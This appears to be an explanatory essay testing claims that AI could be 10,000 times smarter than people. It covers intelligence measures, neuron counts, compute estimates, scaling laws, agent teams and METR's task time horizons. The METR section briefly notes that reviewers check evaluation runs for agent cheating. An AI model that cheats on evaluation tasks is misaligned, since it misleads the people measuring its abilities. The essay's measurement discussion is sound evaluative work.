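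The more serious problem for a multiplier is that complexity depends on the programming language, or what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A world that takes 20 bits to describe on one machine may take 300 on another. The usual answer is that any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed interpreter program, so the two complexities differ by a limited amount. Genewein and colleagues mention this answer but allow that the choice of machine may matter in practice. It could matter a great deal for ratios, because the weights are powers of two. An interpreter only 14 bits long can change a weight by a factor of 16,384, and real interpreters are much longer. A theorist could choose a machine that gives most of the weight to worlds where people do well, or to worlds where they get almost no reward.

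Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use the score to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum, with AIXI at the end and superintelligence somewhere between AIXI and us. They do not use its values literally, and the continuum requires only that minds can be ranked. They also report that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal step up, so a 10,000-fold increase in hardware would not produce a 10,000-fold increase in score.

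### Intelligence as speed of learning

In 2019, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzle tests, proposed instead to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard the new tasks were. He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. The chess program AlphaZero became stronger than any person after playing about 44 million games against itself, but Chollet's measure would give it a lower score for needing so much experience.

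Efficiency can have a true zero, so it can be compared as a multiple. If a person learns to drive in 50 hours, an AI that is 10,000 times as efficient would learn equally well from 18 seconds at the wheel. The multiple stops making sense here, because a car might not reach a single junction in 18 seconds, and no mind can learn from events that haven't happened. If the AI learned to drive anyway, it must have known a lot about driving already, and Chollet's definition requires an adjustment for that knowledge. More generally, the theory behind AIXI sets a limit on how much any system can learn from a given amount of data.

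Current AI systems need far more data than humans do to learn language. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train leading models on more than 10 trillion, about 100,000 times as many. The comparison is imperfect, because evolution prepared the child's brain for language and the child also has eyes, hands and parents. Trained models can also pick up some new tasks from a handful of examples. But the gap is large enough that even people who expect superintelligence soon take it seriously. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wrote in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that two limitations of current AI seemed "especially plausible" to him: data efficiency and learning continually on the job. He also thought that AI might transform AI research without solving either.

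### The objection that intelligence has many dimensions

An AI system can thus be far ahead of people on one measure and far behind on another. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, concluded in 2017 that "smarter than humans" is a confused idea. He saw intelligence as a mixture of many abilities that differs between kinds of minds, rather than a ladder with insects near the bottom and geniuses near the top. Squirrels remember where they buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do, and pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades. Kelly also expected that a mind built to excel in some respects would have to give something up in others.

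The objection works very well against multipliers, because an overall multiple depends on how the skills are combined, and nothing about the machine determines which method is right. An AI might do arithmetic a million times as fast as an accountant, draft contracts ten times as fast as a lawyer and plan building projects half as fast as an engineer. A plain average of those multiples makes it about 333,000 times as good as the humans. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root, makes it 171 times as good. It is half as good if judged by its weakest skill.

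Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but add that there are levels AI hasn't reached. On a second page, *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, they write that if two sisters are each better at one thing, it may be hard to call either of them smarter, but if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, insisting that they are equals starts to look silly. Their argument about the danger of AI depends only on the trend towards more skills at higher levels, not on assigning anyone a precise intelligence level.

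Simple mathematics supports this reply. If one mind is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, it comes out ahead under any set of weights that gives each skill some importance. Kelly's disagreement about the right mixture then no longer affects which mind ranks higher, but the size of the lead still depends on the weights. Suppose the AI in the example improves until it plans building projects twice as fast as the engineer. It is now ahead in all three skills, by an overall factor of 2, of 271 or of about 333,000, depending on the weights.

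So Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim that AI could be smarter than us, but they don't answer Kelly's objection to "10,000 times smarter". They and Kelly still disagree about whether trade-offs would keep any one system from leading in everything that matters. Kelly's examples don't show that trade-offs would do this. People are worse than squirrels at remembering where nuts are, but they took over the planet because they led in the abilities that mattered. A company can also combine a calculator, a chess engine and a language model in one product, which evolution could not do with brains. But Genewein and colleagues warn that the abilities of real systems may stay jagged compared with ours, very strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others.

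### Using the differences between people as the unit

The AI Futures Project defines how far ahead of humans an artificial superintelligence (ASI) must be by using the gap between the median professional and the best one as its unit, which avoids claiming a multiple of intelligence. In the first version, from April 2025, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) required an ASI to be "2x better" than the best professional at every cognitive task, relative to how far that professional is above the median one. The December 2025 version requires the gap between the ASI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at "virtually all" cognitive tasks rather than every one.

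In its footnotes, the AI Futures Project measures "twice the gap" in standard deviations. It imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from whatever process produced the real ones, for instance by sampling parallel Earths. It then converts the share of these people that the AI would beat at the task into standard deviations on a bell curve. If the best human is 5 standard deviations above the median, the ASI must be 10 above that human, or 15 above the median.

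The method resembles IQ scoring, so its result can be converted to an IQ for illustration. The best of 8 billion people is about 6.3 standard deviations above the median. The forecasters' ASI would be 19 standard deviations above it, which corresponds to an IQ of about 385 and a rarity of one in 10⁸⁰. Son's IQ of 10,000 corresponds to 660 standard deviations, far beyond the forecasters' ASI.

This measure depends on how many people practise the task, however. The best of only a thousand people stands about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, which would put an ASI at 9.3 standard deviations. The bar for ASI would therefore be much lower on a task that few people practise than on one that millions do. To avoid this, the AI Futures Project bases its "median professional" on an imaginary population in which everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for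 the job.

The forecasters pay special attention to "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their median estimates make the top researcher at an AI company between 4 and 4.35 times as good at this as the median researcher. To show what the definition implies for actual output, the example here uses 4 and sets the median researcher's output at 1.

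If the gap between the best human researcher and the median is measured as a difference, it is 4 minus 1, or 3 units. The superintelligent researcher must be twice that far above the best human, or 6 units, so it produces 10 units, 2.5 times as much as the best human. If the gap is measured as a ratio, it is two doublings. The AI must then be four doublings above the best human, which makes it 16 times as good as the best human and 64 times as good as the median researcher.

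Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the second method in April 2025 to define a superintelligent AI researcher, a narrower milestone that comes before ASI. The AI's lead over the top researcher had to be twice the top researcher's lead over the median "in log space", meaning counted in doublings. They also described the AI as "2 doublings more" above the top researcher than the top researcher is above the median, which gives the same answer only when the top researcher is 4 times as skilled as the median. At that ratio, the December version, which uses standard deviations, makes the AI 16 times as skilled as the top researcher if the logarithm of skill follows a bell curve, and 2.5 times if skill itself does. The only evidence for either curve comes from people, and both answers lie outside the human range.

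The multiple also varies by skill. An estimate in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* puts the best employee of an AI company at about ten times the median in making good use of computing power. If the AI's lead over the best employee is twice that gap in log space, the AI is 100 times as good as the best employee, though the passage leaves open whether the ceiling on research taste is that high. For the same calculation to give Son's 10,000 times the best human, the best human would have to be 100 times as good as the median professional at virtually every cognitive task.

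The group has mostly set this definition aside in its latest forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on two milestones that don't involve a multiple. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Both can be checked against the choices of real companies and the work of real experts, without imagining parallel Earths.

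## What do ratios of neurons, speed, copies and computing power show?

Multiples of neuron counts, clock speeds and computing power make sense because these quantities have a true zero, which intelligence scales lack. Most of the very large intelligence multipliers start from one of these quantities, and the figure is often roughly right. The weak step is treating a multiple of parts or calculations as the same multiple of intelligence.

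### Neurons

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three times the figure Son used in 2017. Published counts for small fish range from about 4 million neurons in a guppy to about 10 million in an adult zebrafish, so Son's ratio of 10,000 between a person and a goldfish is roughly right. But comparisons with other animals suggest that this ratio is not a good measure of ability.

| Animal | Neurons | Human count divided by the animal's |
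|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 251 billion | 0.34 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 2.6 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 3.1 |
| Dog | 2.3 billion | 38 |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 40 |
| Zebrafish (adult, includes some other cells) | 10 million | 8,600 |
| Guppy | 4.3 million | 20,000 |
| Honey bee | 960,000 | 90,000 |

Intelligence does not rise in proportion to the number of neurons. Elephants have three times as many neurons as people but are not three times as intelligent. Guppies have more than four times as many as honey bees, yet bees find their way home over kilometres and dance to show other bees where the flowers are. The elephant's total is misleading because only a small share of its neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles most perception and planning. According to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* (2015), the elephant's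 cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons, while 97% of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement.

Counting only neurons in the cortex puts people back ahead of elephants. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the human cortex at 16 billion neurons, and *The elephant brain in numbers* estimates 8 billion for the chimpanzee and 9 billion for the gorilla. But the cortical count is less useful as an explanation, because the human lead over the chimpanzee is only twofold. *The uniqueness of the human brain* also reviews three studies in which cortical counts varied by 100% or more from person to person, so two ordinary people can differ by as large a factor as a person and a chimpanzee do. One count also gave the long-finned pilot whale about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human figure.

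People who expect superintelligence often argue instead that if a threefold difference in brain size can separate us from the apes, a machine with a modest physical advantage over the brain could be as far above us as we are above them. They add that machines can grow by much more than a factor of three. The human brain is about three times as large as a great ape's, as *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* notes, and has much the same basic plan. Yet humans have built cities and visited the Moon, and the survival of chimpanzees now depends largely on what humans do.

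This argument shows that ability can rise much faster than brain size, at least over one range. It also makes it hard to believe that human intelligence is a natural ceiling, since evolution had to fit our brains through a birth canal and run them on about 20 watts.

But it doesn't show how much intelligence another tripling would add. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as we do, and they have made no comparable leap over us. Human and ape brains also differ in structure. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. And much of the difference between a city and a troop of chimpanzees arose over the past ten thousand years, as people passed on what they had learned, without any growth in their brains. Yudkowsky and Soares point out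 in If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that decisive advantages like that of the Spanish conquistadors arose without much difference in brain size or architecture.

A factor of 10,000 is a little over eight triplings, and one tripling that went well is not enough evidence to predict what eight more would do.

### Speed

A neuron can fire about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor's clock ticks about 2 billion times a second. This ratio of ten million is ten times what Good guessed in 1965.

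The ratio of a chip's clock speed to a neuron's firing rate would be a ratio of thinking speeds only if a thought took the same number of steps in both. The brain's neurons work in parallel, and a person can recognise a face in a fraction of a second, which leaves time for perhaps a hundred neural firings in a row. A large language model performs billions of multiplications to produce one fragment of a word. Its chips do many of these at once, but they are idle much of the time while the model's parameters load from memory.

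Yudkowsky and Soares allow for some of this. They compare a billion transistor switches a second with 100 neural firings, which also gives a ratio of ten million. They then suppose that a machine needs 1,000 sequential switches to do the work of one neural spike, so a digital mind could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. This explicit calculation gives Son's number, but as a multiple of speed.

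Yudkowsky and Soares offer the calculation as an illustration of what physics permits. Its 1,000 steps cover the signal that a spike carries, but not the process that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no agreed figure for that process, though they would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 further steps in series. The calculation also doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine, or how much it would cost to run.

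Current AI systems are much slower. Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, produces 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and about 2.5 times as many in its fast mode. A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so the standard speed is nearly 2,400 words a minute. Adults typically read silently at about 240 words a minute and type at about 40. The model therefore writes about 10 times as fast as people read and 60 times as fast as they type, or 25 and 150 times in fast mode. These figures are rough, because people compose more slowly than they type, which increases the model's lead, and the model may spend many of its tokens on reasoning that readers never see, which would reduce it.

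Models have a bigger lead in reading speed. Genewein and colleagues write that today's models can take in multiple books in seconds. A person would need 12.5 hours to read two books of 90,000 words each, so a model that took them in over ten seconds would be 4,500 times as fast. Models may therefore already read thousands of times faster than people, but it doesn't follow that they understand the books thousands of times better.

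### How many brains is a computer worth?

Counting calculations instead of clock ticks accounts for the brain doing many things at once. The usual unit is the FLOP/s, one arithmetic operation per second on numbers with a decimal point. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform the brain's tasks.

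He mainly estimated the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does. He also scaled up from artificial systems that do part of the brain's job, such as processing images, and used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. He considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

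A range this wide makes any multiplier based on it uncertain. A computer that performs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s has the computing power of 10,000 brains at Carlsmith's best guess, but 100 at the top of his plausible range and a million at the bottom. Calling it "as powerful as 10,000 human brains" could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, even if "powerful" refers only to computing power and not to intelligence.

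Enough hardware doesn't guarantee a mind, either. Carlsmith pointed out that in 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 reached 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku about 4 × 10¹⁷. Those machines covered the estimates he found most plausible, but nobody had software that could do everything a brain does. Creating that software also takes a lot of computing, because training a system takes far more calculation than running it once. One image classifier he cites needed 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

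### Kurzweil's billion

The futurist Ray Kurzweil used an estimate of the brain's computing power to reach his billion in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His calculation has four steps:

1. One human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second. With the population rounded up to 10¹⁰, all human brains together perform 10²⁶.
2. The price of computing keeps falling, at an increasing rate, until $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations a second in the mid-2040s.
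3. The world spends about $1 trillion a year on computing, enough for a billion of these $1,000 machines. Together they perform 10³⁵ calculations a second.
4. Dividing 10³⁵ by 10²⁶ gives a billion.

Kurzweil concluded that the machine intelligence created in one year around 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. In the first three steps of his argument he counts only calculations, which he then calls intelligence in his conclusion.

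Kurzweil's billion depends mostly on the second step, which now looks far too optimistic. At Carlsmith's price for a 2020 chip, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, $1,000 would buy about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s after 25 years. A trillion dollars would then buy 2.5 times the capacity of all human brains, using Kurzweil's figure for the brain. To reach his billion, computing power per dollar would have to grow by a factor of about 3.3 a year from 2020 onwards.

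Around the publication of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil spoke of expanding intelligence a millionfold by 2045. He was comparing people who have merged with machines to people today. The figure is a thousand times smaller than his earlier one, but the two measure different things, so the drop alone doesn't show that he has become more cautious.

### Ten billion times as much AI in ten years

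Kurzweil's calculation left out better algorithms, which effective compute includes. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three annual rates:

1.5 (better hardware) × 2.5 (more spending on hardware) × 3 (more efficient algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to 10. If the trend lasted a decade, effective compute would grow ten billion (10¹⁰) times. For every AI instance that companies can run today, they could then run more instances than there are people on Earth.

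Ten billion is ten times Gawdat's multiplier and comes from measured trends, but it measures how many more copies of a present-day system the world could run. Genewein and colleagues state that running more copies would not make any individual model more intelligent. They think a large organisation of copies might still be much more capable than its members.

The result is also very sensitive to the annual rates. Without the rounding, it would be 32 billion. Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate of algorithmic progress, sixfold a year rather than threefold, which would make the result about 33 trillion. Similarly, in the updated version of Kurzweil's calculation, the 2.5 would become about two trillion if algorithms also became three times more efficient every year from 2020.

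Spending growth is the hardest to sustain. At 2.5 times a year for ten years, investment in AI hardware would reach about 9,500 times its present level, many times the size of today's world economy. Genewein and colleagues therefore give a second calculation that leaves out spending growth. Better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year, or about a million over a decade. Work that costs $1 billion today would then cost just under $1,000. The million-fold estimate is much safer than the ten-billion-fold one, but the number of copies might still not grow that much, because developers could use the savings to run larger models or do more research.

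### What more training compute buys

How much this growth in compute matters depends on how ability responds to it. Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, then increasing compute ten billion times produces ten equal gains. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it also increases ten billion times.

Scaling laws are the best evidence on this for training. They are formulas, which researchers fit to the results of many training runs, for how a model's errors shrink as its developers use more compute. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. The common form is a power law:

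error ∝ compute^(−α)

In a well-known early fit for language models, α was about 0.05. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord gave the same figure to 80,000 Hours. He said developers had already halved the error by using a million times as much compute, but halving it again would take another millionfold increase. At this rate, ten billion times the compute would only reduce the error to about a third of its starting value.

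Prediction error is different from ability, however, and language models became far more useful over the halving that Ord describes. A small improvement at each step can determine whether a model finishes a long proof or goes wrong partway, so slow progress in prediction can produce sudden progress on a task. Scaling laws do show that 10,000 times the compute doesn't make a model 10,000 times better at what its developers trained it to do.

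Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Ord finds poor returns here too, estimating that using 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning helps about as much as using 100 times as much when the model answers a question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that this estimate rests on little data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The falling cost matters for forecasts because new methods can keep making each level cheaper to reach even if returns to compute are poor with today's methods.

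### What more copies buy

Ten thousand copies of a translation system can translate ten thousand contracts at once without coordination, so output rises in proportion to the number of copies. But most people who predict superintelligence have harder work in mind, such as solving a single scientific problem.

The simplest way to use copies on one problem is to let each try alone and keep the best attempt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give a formula for the result. If the scores of individual attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is about

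μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. By this approximation, which runs slightly high, the best of 100 attempts is about 3 standard deviations above the average, the best of 10,000 about 4.3, and the best of ten billion about 6.8. Increasing the number of copies a millionfold, from 10,000 to ten billion, adds only 2.5 standard deviations.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 12 long tasks, including writing faster code for chips and turning a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Each agent used a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, and had 12 hours. Fifty agents working separately achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 did. Putting all the agents in one team helped at first, but on all four tasks where the researchers tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64.

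Splitting 100 agents into ten separate teams of ten worked best on most tasks. On average, the best of these teams scored 27% higher than the best of 100 agents working alone. The gain was largest on the proof task, where the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. So copies can add quality as well as speed when they share what they find. At equal cost, teams of the small model beat a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, on four of eight tasks. But all the tasks had an automatic scorer to pick out the best answer, which many important problems lack.

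In other experiments, the benefit of using a team of agents depended on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 set-ups, giving both the same amount of compute. The best kind of team did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, because its agents could divide the job into parts. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at a planning game in which each step depended on earlier ones, and the worst did 70% worse. Teams also tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in results.

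Communication between agents also takes computing power. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as agents were added, while token use grew with the square of the number of agents, so twice as many agents used four times as many tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found that each agent became more efficient at first, before coordination overhead outweighed the benefits.

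Researchers disagree about whether teams can do anything that one agent could not do with the same resources. A Stanford study found that a single agent with as much compute as a team was almost always at least as good, according to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. But according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley found that teams scored higher even when single agents had plenty of time, and that only a team could finish one of the tasks. The results may differ because the studies used different tasks. Stanford used text-only reasoning questions, where passing work between agents loses information. In the Microsoft and Berkeley paper, teams helped most on long jobs where agents could check their progress along the way. Wang and colleagues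 also chose tasks of this kind.

There is stronger evidence that larger groups of agents work faster than that they produce better work. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest improvement came between one agent and ten. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 or 30 caught up with more time. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technologist Ramez Naam concludes from results like these that adding agents increases speed much more than intelligence, and that even billions of copies of today's models might not make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

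The most impressive achievement of a large group of agents so far is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 agents found in 88 hours. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, gave less than 10% of the credit to the use of many agents and most of it to the underlying model. He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because of the cost. Naam's conclusion lacks the same evidence, since nobody has published a controlled comparison of groups this large.

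Economists estimate the speed-up by assuming that N workers finish a shared task about N^λ times as fast as one worker, where λ is 1 for work that divides perfectly and lower when workers get in one another's way. According to Understanding AI, Ord puts λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, about the same as for human teams. Ten thousand agents would then work 100 to 630 times as fast as one. If λ was in the same range for the Navier–Stokes agents, a single agent would have needed between one and about six years.

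### Three ways to spend 10,000 times the compute

Suppose a company has an AI agent that works about as well as a good engineer, and then gets 10,000 times as much computing power.

It could run 10,000 copies, which would do 10,000 times as much work as one copy if they worked on separate jobs. If they shared one project that would take a single agent a year, they would finish in between 14 hours and three and a half days, based on Ord's range. If each copy tried the whole problem alone, the best attempt would be about 4 standard deviations better than the average one. That could be a brilliant solution or only a slightly better one, depending on how much the agent's attempts vary. More copies don't help if they all fail for the same reason.

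Extra chips would not make one agent think anywhere near 10,000 times as fast, because a language model normally has to produce one token before it can work out the next. Claude Opus 5's fast mode runs at 2.5 times the standard speed. The company could instead let the agent think for longer, but the gains vary a great deal. On a machine-learning task that Wang and colleagues tested, doubling the working time from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Naam writes that many scores rise roughly with the logarithm of thinking time, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. If that were five points, 10,000 times as much thinking would add 20 points.

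Finally, the company could train a larger model. Developers usually increase model size and data together, so 10,000 times the compute means a model 100 times as large, trained on 100 times as much data. Under the early scaling law, its prediction error would fall to about 63% of the old model's. Each answer would take around 100 times as much computing power to produce. The data would also be hard to find, since developers already train leading models on more than 10 trillion words and would need over 1,000 trillion. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, so most of the new data would have to come from simulations, practice tasks or other models.

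The larger model is the most likely of the three to have abilities that the original agent lacked, which are what a multiplier like Son's is supposed to describe. It is also the hardest to predict, because the scaling law forecasts only its errors on text, and nobody has a formula for predicting scientific discoveries from those errors. The company could also use its 10,000 copies for AI research, in the hope that faster research would lead to a better model than any of these purchases would provide.

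## How far are today's systems from people on the yardsticks in use?

As of December 2026, AI has helped to solve problems that the best human experts could not, and it forecasts world events about as well as professionals do. It still falls short of a competent employee in much everyday research work. Researchers express these gaps as hours of human work, points on an index or results against people. The hours look most like a multiplier, because they have a true zero and have grown thousands-fold. But they measure the length of tasks, and doubling the length of a task does not double the intelligence it requires.

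### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR first pays people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

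odds of success = (H ÷ t)^k

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% horizon, because the odds of success are even when t equals H. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

For example, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, has a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours. With horizons of 16 and 4 hours, k is 1, so the odds of success are 16 hours divided by the length of the task. That gives odds of 16 to 1 (a 94% chance) for a one-hour task and 1 to 4 (20%) for a 64-hour task.

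The 64-hour figure is an extrapolation. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the longest task in the set takes a person about 30 hours. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and METR's 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours.

When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. An agent using GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore only a rough guide to how difficult it is for an AI.

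### How fast horizons are growing

METR first found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it published version 1.1, which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time for the whole period stayed the same, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 (about sevenfold growth a year) and 89 days for those since 2024 (about seventeenfold).

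These rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. With the old task set, the doubling times were 165 and 109 days. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The figures for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 are METR's from January 2026, and those for GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

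| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (first ChatGPT) | November 2022 | 30 seconds | None reported |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
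| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | None reported |

The last row reflects METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the work-week figure and for a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

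METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low if the people METR timed were unusually slow or fast, and counting those people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's strongest people tended to get the hardest tasks, a bias that remains untested.

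Witkin makes a more basic objection in *Against the METR graph*, that the tasks are contrived and the people METR timed were a small, biased sample of its staff's peers. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people and rarely penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges that real work differs in these ways. These differences are good reasons not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's job, but Witkin also says the benchmark reveals almost nothing of substance. That seems too strong, since the time horizons of models released a few years apart differ by a factor of thousands.

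### Why twice the horizon is not twice the intelligence

Between the first ChatGPT model and GPT-6 Astra, METR's time horizon rose from 30 seconds to about 40 hours, a factor of 4,800 in under four years. That is about half of Masayoshi Son's figure of 10,000. But it compares one AI model with another, not with people, and nothing in METR's method implies that the newer model is 4,800 times as intelligent as the older one.

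Under the formula, a doubling in the Mythos Preview example doubles the odds of success at every task. The chance of finishing a one-hour task rises from 94% to 97%, and the chance of finishing a 64-hour task rises from 20% to 33%. Those gains could be worth a lot of money, but neither doubles performance.

Equal percentage increases in the time horizon also don't represent equal improvements. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

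One of the method's main authors adds, in notes published by METR (2026), that doubling the horizon does not double how much work people can automate. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take longer to fix. Some jobs are also worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR can't measure horizons at a 99% success rate because it would need about 300 varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

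Time horizon stops working as a unit at the point where superintelligence would begin. The same METR author says there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, because it could manage a project of any length that a person could. On this scale, such a system would be infinitely far ahead of GPT-6 Astra but only level with people. METR's method also cannot place tasks that no person has finished, because they have no human completion time.

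### From test tasks to real work

OpenAI has begun to publish how well its agents do the real work of its own researchers, most recently in *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

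OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on real work that takes people around two or three hours, while GPT-6 Astra does so on METR tasks that take people about a week. Much of that gap may come from which people are timed. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam writes that experts in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as 40 hours might then take an OpenAI engineer four.

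The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam estimates horizons of about 9 minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. Even a tenfold difference in human speed would not explain the whole gap. He also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends implied.

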